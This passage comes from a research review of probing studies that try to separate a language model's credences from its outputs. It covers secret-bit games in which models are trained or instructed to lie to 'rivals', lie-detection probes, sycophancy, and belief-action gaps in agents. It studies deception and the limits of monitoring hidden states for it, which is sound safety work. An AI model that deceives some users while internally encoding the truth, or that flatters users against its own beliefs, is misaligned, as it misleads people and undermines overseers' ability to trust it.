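The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted and tested on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and scored against the correct answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, an AUROC of about 0.85 given an average floor of 0.53 and an average ceiling of 0.89. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

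These results depend on the choice of layer. In middle layers, the probes usually still tracked the correct answer when Bob appeared, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. Researchers can apply this rule using only Alice's prompts, which matters because in practice they would not know the right answers in the untrustworthy setting.

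The correct answer could still be read from the last layer. A probe fitted there to the correct answers in Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.867 for the equivalent probe in Alice's prompts. So when a late-layer probe fitted on Alice's prompts went wrong, information about the correct answer was usually still present. The fitting data did not determine whether the probe would track the correct answer or the model's output, because the two were the same on every prompt where the model had learned Alice's role. Mallen and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity.

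Researchers can fit unsupervised probes on Bob's prompts without knowing the answers, but this didn't help contrast-consistent search, which recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when fitted on all the prompts. Usefully, though, it rarely switched to following the output.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while its hidden states encode the right one, but weaker evidence that the probes measure the model's credence. Probes fitted to Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also tended not to follow the output when Alice appeared, so Bob's mistakes seem to persist in the hidden states too. If persisting there were enough to make an answer a credence, the model would have contradictory credences.

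The models also may not have preferred to say something false. In four of the twelve datasets, the prompt asks whether Alice or Bob *thinks* that something is true, so a model that answers "no" for Bob may be reporting his opinion correctly.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the ambiguity between the truth and the model's answer in a simpler game. It is a single-author preprint, and the models' answers are only one token long, but the game can separate properties that usually coincide.

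The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival, asks for the value, and supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The letters and their meanings change on every trial, so a model can't succeed by always writing the same letter. Jayabahu records four labels for each trial.

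| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit that the task calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | 0 if it is the earlier of the two letters in the alphabet, 1 if it is the later | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted answer | The bit that the model actually reports | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

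Some models only received an instruction to deceive rivals, while Jayabahu trained others with rewards. The original scheme gave 1 for a truthful answer to an ally and −1 for a false one, and 1.5 for a false answer to a rival and −2 for a truthful one. If a model has credence m that the bit is 1, its expected reward is 1.5m − 2(1−m) for telling a rival "0" and 1.5(1−m) − 2m for telling it "1". The difference is 3.5(2m − 1), so "0" is the better answer whenever m is above 0.5. An observer who saw only the answer "0" and assumed the model was rewarded for being truthful would infer a credence below 0.5.

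A probe could correct this mistake if it measured the credence, but fitting it on ally trials does not ensure that it does. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal on those trials, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so fitting to either label gives the same probe. Adding more ally trials or testing the probe on held-out ally trials would not help.

The two interpretations make opposite predictions about rival trials. To see why, consider every pair of rival trials in which one has a secret bit of 1 and the other a secret bit of 0. The truth AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the bit-1 trial scores higher. The prescribed answer is the reverse of the bit, so its AUROC is the share of the same pairs in which the bit-0 trial scores higher. Each pair counts towards one AUROC or the other, and a tie counts as half towards each. For any probe fitted on ally trials,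 therefore,

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

Here is an example with four rival trials.

| Rival trial | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The pairs are A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. The bit-1 trial scores higher only in B–C, so the truth AUROC is 1/4. The bit-0 trial scores higher in the other three pairs, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 3/4.

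A truth AUROC near 0 is the same result as an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer, and a perfectly reversed ranking contains as much information about which answer is true as a perfect one. This equivalence holds whatever the model does, so the result cannot show whether the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

### Fitting on both roles

Jayabahu compared probes fitted on ally trials with probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, using the secret bit as the label for both. The bit and the prescribed answer differ on every rival trial, so a probe for the prescribed answer no longer fits the labels in the mixed data. The table gives the truth AUROC of both kinds of probe at the last layer, on held-out rival trials.

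| Model | Share of rival trials answered falsely | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
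| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The Gemma models trained with rewards lied to rivals on every trial. The probe fitted on ally data ranked these trials almost perfectly backwards, but the probe fitted on mixed data ranked them perfectly from the same hidden states. The first probe's low score is therefore not evidence that the models had lost the information.

The mixed-fitted probe is not the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, because a reversed probe would fail on ally trials, which were half of the fitting data. The two probes' directions were also about 57 degrees apart at layer 32 of 42 in Gemma, while opposite directions would be 180 degrees apart. The mixed-fitted probe also can't be using a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role. In such a sum, a higher prescribed answer always moves the score the same way, but the truth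 rises with the prescribed answer for allies and falls with it for rivals.

The last two models in the table answered allies truthfully but learned to give rivals the same answer every time. That answer is false about half the time, so their overall rate of false answers resembles that of a model that sometimes lies. The ally-fitted probes worked fairly well on these models, even though the bit and the prescribed answer also coincided on their ally trials. This aliasing makes it impossible to know in advance which of the two a probe will track on rival trials, but the probe may still track the right one.

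In models where the ally-fitted probe reversed, it usually ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer. In one Gemma run, its AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27. This pattern agrees with Mallen and colleagues' findings and suggests that a researcher with only trustworthy examples should avoid late layers. But the layer where the change begins differs between model families, so no fixed depth is safe for such a probe.

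The comparison between the two probes is not quite fair, because mixed fitting used 700 trials and ally fitting about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The results show that the bit is readable, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. A more practical problem is that mixed fitting needs deceptive cases with known answers, and a developer who only suspects a model of lying has none.

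The rewards themselves do not seem to explain the reversal. Jayabahu compared eight pairs of models from other families, each with one version trained with rewards and one only instructed to deceive. Both versions always lied to rivals and never to allies, and every probe scored 0.000. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 after training with rewards and at least 0.985 when the model was only instructed to deceive. But the instructed model lied to rivals on only 73.5% of trials, so the difference may not mean that training taught the model to hide the truth.

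### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare probe results across prompts or stages of training, fitting a new probe each time, so a change in the result may come from the model or from the new probe. To separate the two, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions about rivals, without changing the model's weights, and used one wording as a reference. For each of the other fourteen, Jayabahu fitted a new probe to that wording's ally trials and also used the same "frozen" probe from the reference wording.

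On rival trials, the frozen probe's truth AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes' ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted probes' scores alone would suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth. Differences in behaviour did not explain the spread in those scores, since the model lied to rivals equally often under two wordings, about 80% of the time, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 for one and 0.080 for the other.

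The ambiguity is clearest for the wording with the score of 0.080. On that wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials they scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. If each probe's output is taken as the model's credence, the refitted probe's score would mean that the model mostly told rivals what it believed, and the frozen probe's score would mean that it mostly lied to them. These interpretations imply opposite preferences, and a researcher with only ally trials cannot choose between them.

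Freezing a probe does not always solve the problem either, because a probe fitted on one task may not measure the same thing in another. When Jayabahu applied the mixed-fitted probes from the game above to a version where the model had to work out the bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model. Probes refitted to the new version reached 1.000.

### A bit that the model must work out

In the original game, the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe that recovers it may only be reading a copy of the prompt rather than something the model believes. Jayabahu regards this as the most important limit on the result and designed the second version of the game to test it.

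In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer items than Q and 0 otherwise, so the bit is 0. Swapping the two numbers or changing "fewer" to "more" would make it 1, but doing both would leave it at 0. A probe cannot get the bit from a weighted sum of which queue is longer and whether the rule uses "fewer" or "more", for the same reason that it could not get the truth from a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the role.

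In Gemma-2-9B, probes could read both ingredients perfectly at layers 8 and 16, while probes for the bit itself were near chance. By layer 24, the mixed-fitted probe read the bit perfectly. When the prompt stated the bit, probes could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computes the answer in its middle layers and that the probe does not just copy a token or do the comparison itself. Probes fitted on two of the four question templates also recovered the bit on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 on.

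This version of the game did not reproduce the main result. Three attempts to train a model with rewards failed, so the Gemma model was only instructed to deceive. It answered 54.5% of rival trials falsely and 73.3% of ally trials correctly. The probe fitted on ally trials fell below chance in some layers, but no lower than 0.374.

The errors on ally trials make it harder to treat the probe's score as the model's credence. The model had no evident reason to mislead an ally, so it should have been right nearly every time if it held the right credence and used it. It may have known the bit and made a mistake with the letter code, or the probe may have picked up a result that the later layers did not reliably use. The data do not settle this, partly because the perfect AUROC comes from rival trials rather than the ally trials where the errors occurred.

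### Whether the direction affects the answer

To test whether the models rely on what the probes measure, Jayabahu also added each probe's direction to the hidden state just before the answer, or subtracted it, and counted how often the model then told a rival the truth.

In one of the Gemma models that always lied to rivals, adding the mixed-fitted direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical hidden state. In the instructed Gemma model, when the bit was 1, truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the mixed-fitted direction, while the ally-fitted direction moved the rate from 16% to 93%. The mixed-fitted direction therefore influenced behaviour less, although it was the better measure of truth. The ordering was similar in a Qwen model trained with rewards, although a very large dose of the mixed-fitted direction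 raised the rate to 57%.

In the instructed Gemma model, the effect was also the opposite of what a change in credence should produce. A model that lies to rivals should say "0" more often as it becomes more confident that the bit is 1, but adding the direction for a bit of 1 made it say "1" more often, at least at moderate doses. The intervention may have biased the model towards answering "1". Alternatively, the model may have already decided how to answer by layer 32, so that a change in its credence came too late to matter. Jayabahu notes that adding the same vector on every trial cannot distinguish a bias towards one answer from the use of a truth feature.

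Removing the direction did not change the model's behavior, but this was no more informative, because a newly fitted probe could still recover the bit perfectly. Interventions by Mallen and colleagues also had fairly small effects in the middle layers, where their probes transferred best, though they suspect this was because the model coped badly with altered hidden states. These results do not prove that the models ignore the truth when they lie, since a model that reliably gives rivals the opposite of the bit must use information about the bit somewhere. But the experiments have not shown that the model uses the direction that best measures the bit.

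### Which falsehoods share a direction

Bob's mistakes and the rival's false bits are artificial, and a model may represent other kinds of falsehood differently. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected statements covering five kinds of truth: definitional, factual, logical, ethical, and truth within a work of fiction. Probes fitted to any one kind worked well on the others, but they were close to chance on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

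One of these consists of sycophantic answers, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions with no other context and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again with a short biography in which the user claimed relevant expertise and gave a preferred answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie and used cases where the model kept its original answer as controls.

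This dataset comes close to the problem of separating credences from preferences, because the label depends on the model's first answer, not the correct one. But calling the switch a lie assumes that the model's credence did not change. Hearing that a mathematician from Berkeley favours answer A is a reason to become more confident in A. If the model became more confident in this way, it believed its answer both when it switched and when it did not, and a credence probe should score the two cases about equally. The AUROC of 0.55 fits this explanation as well as it fits a separate representation for sycophantic lies.

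In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true or false statements follow. Since the user now expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. Under these labels, a probe that tracks literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracks what the user expects should have an AUROC near 1. The ordinary truth probes had an AUROC near 0.5, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe fitted to this dataset and tested on the five ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.28.

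A probe fitted to all the datasets together still worked well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that a probe fitted to one kind of statement finds a mixture of the two. Their finding about transfer is convincing, but the name "truth direction" needs care here because, to do well under these labels, the general probe must rank true statements above false ones in ordinary prompts and reverse that order after the instruction to be dishonest. In the secret-bit game, such a probe would track the prescribed answer.

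The failure on sycophancy is partly a result of the second phase of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ying and colleagues fitted probes to four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic answers. After this training, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 for the Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for the one with 8 billion. The directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth also became less similar. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than the models they come from. It could also mean that training made the models give more weight to what users say, in which case it changed their credences as well as their output preferences.

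Their interventions gave a result similar to the secret-bit game's. On factual questions in the 8-billion-parameter model, adding directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while adding a general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and the general direction partly reflected sycophancy, which the questions did not involve. Still, a direction that classifies many kinds of falsehood may be a poor guide to what the model uses to answer any particular question.

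### How the fitting prompts determine the score

Researchers train many lie-detection probes to tell whether a model was instructed to be honest or dishonest, without using truth labels. The model receives one of these instructions, followed by a statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how much the choice of instructions matters. They used the same statement after both instructions and left out its last five tokens, so that the probe could not learn from whether the statement turned out to be true.

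They fitted 2,000 probes to Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of statements, the layer and the tokens probed. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the pair of instructions explained 71.0%.

The choice of instructions mattered most on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts and separately asks them what they believe. A probe fitted with general instructions to be an honest or a deceptive person had an AUROC of 0.374, while one fitted with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose the second probe because it did best on this dataset, which could exaggerate the improvement. But when they repeatedly chose a probe on half the data and tested it on the other half, the same probe did best nine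 times out of ten, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Probes fitted directly to examples from each dataset did much better, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

The experiment supports the conclusion that the instructions largely determine what a probe detects. Natarajan and colleagues take the instructions' influence as evidence for a stronger conclusion, that the probes detect an intent to deceive. But only the instruction changes within each pair, so a probe can succeed by detecting any effect of that change, including the model's recognition of a role it has been asked to play.

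In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the general probe marked the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. Such a probe would track the prescribed answer and could have an AUROC below 0.5. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains their result.

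Jayabahu gives a simple way to check how far the label "received a dishonest instruction" differs from the label "lied". Suppose that half the trials have each instruction, that every dishonest instruction asks for a lie, and that the model answers in its own words. The two labels then agree on a share of trials equal to

½ × [(1 − rate of lying when told to be honest) + rate of lying when told to be dishonest].

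In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to be dishonest, so its behavior matched the instruction on 78.5% of trials. The other 21.5% could show whether a probe tracks the instruction or the model's actual lying, which would be impossible to test if the model always obeyed.

When Jayabahu ran this kind of test on Gemma-2-9B, the result depended on how the instruction was worded. Jayabahu trained the probes to recognise a dishonest instruction in four wordings, then tested them on a fifth, under which the model sometimes answered truthfully despite the instruction. Only two of the five wordings produced enough lies and truthful answers to compare. At the last layer, the AUROC for ranking lies above truthful answers was 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for the other.

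## Tasks where the correct credence can be calculated

To check whether a probe's readings are on the right scale, researchers need claims whose correct credence is an intermediate value such as 0.8. Easy facts don't work because their correct credence is near 0 or 1. Researchers can create suitable claims by building a small artificial world with known rules, where Bayes' rule gives the correct credence for any evidence. A model's own credence may still differ from the correct one.

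### Recommending flights to a user with unknown tastes

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model recommends flights to a user. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one the user preferred. The user has a fixed weight for each feature (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), which the model doesn't know, and prefers the flight with the highest weighted sum.

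A separate program, the ideal assistant, solves the task exactly. It keeps a probability for each possible set of weights, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility for the user.

In a simplified case, a user choosing between two flights cares only about price and duration. The user is either thrifty, with weights of −1 for price and −0.5 for duration, or hurried, with weights of −0.5 for price and −1 for duration. On scales from 0 to 1, flight A has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.8, and flight B has a price of 0.7 and a duration of 0.1.

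| | Utility for a thrifty user | Utility for a hurried user | Expected utility with credence 0.8 in "thrifty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | −0.60 | −0.90 | −0.66 |
| Flight B | −0.75 | −0.45 | −0.69 |

The ideal assistant recommends A, as it would at any credence above 0.75, so we can't determine its exact credence from the recommendation alone. The utilities in the table are the user's. A model with its own output preference, such as one for cheap flights, might recommend something else.

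Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B from an earlier study. The Bayes-trained model learned from the ideal assistant's recommendations, and the answer-trained model learned from the flights users preferred. The Bayes-trained model agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, the answer-trained model did so 69% of the time, and the original Gemma was near the chance rate of 33%.

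True answers make worse training data because they sometimes contradict the best available inference. The user's earlier choices don't fully reveal the weights, so even the ideal assistant picks the user's preferred flight only 81% of the time in the fifth round. The Bayes-trained model also predicted the users' actual choices better.

Its mistakes were also more reasonable. When it recommended the wrong flight, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-trained model.

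### Probes fitted to the ideal belief

Tsvilodub and colleagues used distributional probes, which read a hidden state and give a probability to each of five possible weights. The usual probe outputs one number, which can't describe a belief spread over five weights. They used a separate linear probe for each feature.

The measure of error was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. If the ideal assistant gave two weights probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the probe gave each 0.5, the divergence would be 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. Giving all five weights equal probability gave a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes averaged 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the answer-trained model. In the original Gemma, they did no better than equal probabilities.

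That last result is a useful control because the original model's prompt also contained the user's earlier choices. If the probes could compute the weights from those choices alone, they should have succeeded there too. The fine-tuned models must therefore have computed something related to the ideal belief, which the probes could read from around layers 15 to 25 onwards. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not change the divergence, as expected if the models ignored the order of the evidence, as Bayes' rule does.

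But the probes were fitted to the ideal assistant's probabilities, because nobody could observe the model's own credences. Fitting therefore moves a probe's output towards the ideal belief wherever the hidden states allow it. If a model were overconfident, with odds that were always the square of the ideal odds, fitting could give the probe half the weights needed to report the model's actual credence. The probe would then output the ideal belief, and the low divergence would hide the model's overconfidence.

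A test with erratic users shows how uncertain the scale of a reading can be. When users chose at random in one or three rounds, the ideal assistant became less certain, but the decoded probabilities stayed too extreme. The divergence for the Bayes-trained model rose to 0.52 with one random choice and 0.58 with three. Raising the decoded probabilities to a power of about 0.2 and rescaling them to add up to 1 reduced the divergence to 0.08 and 0.06, respectively. This correction turns odds of 16 to 1 into about 1.7 to 1.

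Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the probes exaggerate certainty here because they were fitted only to consistent users. The model itself might also have been overconfident about erratic users. Comparing the probes' outputs with the ideal belief can't show whether it was, because the ideal belief is the credence the model should have, which may differ from the one it has.

### Injecting a belief

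To test whether the models use what the probes read, Tsvilodub and colleagues made a prototype hidden state for each feature and direction, such as a strong dislike of long flights. Each prototype is an average over the 500 training conversations in which the ideal assistant believed most strongly that the user had that preference. They blended it in equal parts with the model's own hidden states, across eight layers and 33 tokens, starting at the token that revealed the user's fourth choice.

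They then gave the ideal assistant the same belief directly and checked whether its recommendation changed, which it did in 31% to 38% of cases. They measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates. The first is how often the model switched to the same flight as the ideal assistant when the ideal assistant's recommendation changed. The second is how often the model kept its own recommendation when the ideal assistant's did not change. A model that never switched would score 0.5.

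The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the answer-trained model 0.52. Random vectors of the same size barely changed any recommendations, and small edits also did little. On a tuning sample, full replacement at a handful of tokens in one layer gave only 0.55, so the belief seems to be spread over many positions. The probes could still read the belief in the last layers, but editing it there had no effect.

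This is better evidence of a usable belief than the interventions by Marks and Tegmark, who measured only a shift towards the word TRUE. An injected dislike of long flights should lead the model to answer "1", "2" or "3" depending on which flights are on offer, so a bias towards one of those answers can't explain a score of 0.77.

The edit may still have changed a preference rather than a belief. Because the utilities are weighted sums, the only part of the belief that affects the ideal recommendation is the average weight for each feature. Lowering the average weight for price by 0.5 therefore changes every recommendation in the same way as keeping the belief fixed and giving the model its own distaste for expensive flights, with a weight of 0.5. This is another case of the credence-utility tie. Asking the edited model to choose for a different user would help distinguish the two, because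 only a general distaste should carry over. The study reports no such test.

The score of 0.52 is weaker evidence that the answer-trained model ignores its belief, because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and tokens that worked for the Bayes-trained model. Other layers and tokens might work better for the answer-trained model.

They also exchanged prototypes between the two models. Prototypes from the Bayes-trained model raised the answer-trained model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse exchange lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. The answer-trained model still didn't reach 0.77, so the models seem to differ in how they use a belief as well as in the belief itself. Another possible reason for the gap is that fine-tuning changed how each model encodes beliefs, so that prototypes from one work less well in the other.

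### From the decoded belief to the choice

If a model turned its belief into a recommendation perfectly, replacing that last step with an explicit calculation shouldn't improve the result. To test this, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the belief decoded before the final round, calculated the average weight for each feature, and applied the ideal assistant's expected-utility rule.

| | Agreement with the ideal assistant: the model's own choice | Decoded belief plus expected-utility rule | Gain |
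|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-trained model | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Answer-trained model | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

They conclude that the Bayes-trained model performs about as well as its beliefs allow, while the answer-trained model encodes information that it doesn't fully use. This comes close to measuring belief and choice separately, and the utilities are known because they are the user's.

However, the gain of 0.09 may not measure a failure to act on a belief. The probes were trained on labelled examples of the ideal belief, which the answer-trained model never saw. As in Liu and colleagues' comparison of probes with outputs, the labels may have produced part of the gain by correcting the scale of the readings. Even if the whole gain came from information that the model held but didn't use in its answers, it wouldn't indicate an output preference, because an imprecise final step in producing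 the answer would create the same gap.

The pattern was also less clear in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 0.03 for the Bayes-trained version and 0.10 for the answer-trained one, much as in Gemma, but in Qwen 2.5 7B they were 0.07 and 0.06. Injecting beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

A more controlled experiment confirms that training can disconnect a belief from a choice without removing the belief. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences from an artificial process with two hidden variables. Both variables helped predict the sequence, but only one, the task variable, affected the later reward. The researchers could calculate the correct belief about each variable exactly.

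They tested without a probe whether the network used the irrelevant variable in its decisions. They swapped one sequence for another that called for the same belief about the task variable but a different belief about the irrelevant one, so any change in the decision had to come from the irrelevant variable. After fine-tuning on examples that ignored this variable, the part of the belief that mattered for the next token was still 98% as readable as before, but the irrelevant variable's effect on decisions had fallen to 15% of its original size. In a network that earned the same reward but was trained to stay close to its original behaviour, the effect stayed at full size.

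Ignoring the irrelevant variable did not make these networks perform worse, whereas ignoring the user's tastes makes flight recommendations worse. The result therefore shows that the disconnection can happen, but not that it explains the answer-trained model.

### Splitting regret in a grid world

In the flight task, the user supplies the utilities. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a model's own values as well as its beliefs. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a 9-by-9 grid and asked it to move left, right, up or down. The model has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The map shows everything, including the model's position, so the correct credence in the true state is 1.

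The researchers estimated beliefs with probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The position probe was a nonlinear network, and the other two were linear. They multiplied the three sets of probabilities and discarded impossible combinations to get a belief over complete states of the game.

Okcu and colleagues estimated values by inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding values that would make the observed choices sensible. Each state's value is a weighted sum of the components of gpt-oss-20b's average hidden state there. The probability of a move is proportional to e raised to the value of the state it leads to. The researchers adjusted the weights until these probabilities fitted the model's moves.

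With a belief and a set of values, one can calculate how much expected value a move gives up compared with always knowing the best move. Okcu and colleagues split this expected regret into two parts:

- R, the belief-action gap, is the expected value of the best single move under the decoded belief minus that of the move the model made.
- I, the value of perfect information, is the expected value of choosing with the state known minus that of the best single move under the decoded belief.

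Suppose the decoded belief gives 0.8 to position A and 0.2 to position B, and the estimated values are as follows.

| Move | Value if the agent is at A | Value if the agent is at B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| Right | 4 | 9 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5 |

If the model moves right, R = 8 − 5 = 3. An agent that knew its position would go left at A and right at B, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, so I = 9.8 − 8 = 1.8. The total regret is 4.8. R suggests that the model failed to act on the belief, and I reflects the expected value lost by not knowing the state.

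Okcu and colleagues calculated both quantities for 3,194 decisions, before and after the model reasoned in text. For the earlier measurement, they made the model choose a move immediately.

| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | States not used to fit the probes, before | States not used to fit the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
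| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

The moves fitted the decoded beliefs better after reasoning, but the beliefs became less precise. On new states, the position probe found the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. It was within one step 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning improves the link between belief and action without making the belief more precise.

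A less precise probe alone could produce the same pattern. In the example, suppose the decoded belief in position A falls from 0.8 to 0.6, while the values and the move stay the same. Left and right then both have an expected value of 6, so R falls from 3 to 0, and I rises from 1.8 to 3.6. R falls because the decoded belief has become too vague to favour a different move, although the model is no more consistent than before. Okcu and colleagues also checked the decisions on which every probe identified the correct state, and R again fell and I rose. But the decoded beliefs became more spread out there too, so this check doesn't rule out a less precise probe as the cause.

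### Values that absorb mistaken beliefs

The value estimates are the weakest part of the study. On new states, they predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for picking one of the four directions at random. A large R may therefore mean only that the estimated values are wrong. In the example, if moving right at A were worth 7.75 instead of 4, R would be 0.

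The comparison between results before and after reasoning has a related problem. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values for each stage, and those fitted after reasoning predicted the moves better. Better-fitting values tend to rank the model's actual move higher, which lowers R even if the model has not become more consistent.

Poor features probably don't fully explain the low accuracy. In a similar experiment on a grid with four rooms, the same kind of value model predicted 45.4% of the language model's own moves when fitted to them, but 96.0% of the best moves when fitted to those instead. The hidden states contain enough information to rank moves well, but the language model's behaviour doesn't follow one simple ranking of states.

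The fitting procedure also does not fully separate the model's values from its beliefs. It compares the four moves as if the model knew its true position, so it attributes every choice to values. Suppose a model is at A but believes it is at B, and moves right because that is the best move at B. The procedure will infer that the model values the cell to the right of A. R then combines these estimated values with the decoded belief, which counts the mistake twice. Researchers could avoid this by fitting values to the moves using expected values under the decoded belief, but any error in the probe would then carry over into the estimated values.

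The assumption that the model knows its position may be fairly accurate in this game, since the map states it. Okcu and colleagues asked the model whether the neighbouring cells were blocked for 15 positions, and it was always right. The probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction and whether the model had reasoned. In three other cases the model correctly reported a wall and still chose to walk into it. The questions may have prompted it to work out something it had not used when choosing. But if it did know its position, much of the uncertainty in I comes from the probe rather than the model.

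When the favoured move changed during reasoning, these reports rarely changed with it. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points to ask for a move and, in a smaller sample, for answers to six yes/no questions about the current state. Only 14 of 682 changes in the favoured move came with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. This doesn't establish that the changes came from preferences, because the questions didn't cover which route was shortest, and a new belief about the route would change the move without altering any of the answers.

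### What an edit can identify

Interventions alone don't remove this ambiguity. An edit to a hidden state that flips an answer may have changed the model's credence, how much it values being right in each case, or its leaning towards a particular word. In the secret-bit game, for example, adding the direction for a bit of 1 mostly made a model say "1", although a lying model that believed the bit was 1 should say "0".

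Edits to text have the same problem. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that its second-favourite move was correct. The insertion always made the model favour the suggested move when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and often did so at higher probabilities. The sentence may have raised the model's credence that the move was good, or the model may just have followed the text in its reasoning. Adding to the hidden states a direction associated with a move produced the intended change only 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction did.

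Varying the stakes can separate some of these possibilities. Take the sceptical model again, with its credence of 0.2. If a right "no" earns 1 point and a right "yes" earns k points, it switches to "yes" when 0.2k exceeds 0.8, at k = 4. Now suppose an edit lowers this switching point to 2. Four different changes could have done this:

- The credence rose from 0.20 to 0.33. The odds doubled from 1/4 to 1/2, so the switching point halved.
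- The model gained a fixed bonus of 0.4 for saying "yes", whether or not it is right. It now switches when 0.2k + 0.4 exceeds 0.8.
- The model now values being right with a "yes" twice as much as before.
- The model now values every point twice as much if the claim is true.

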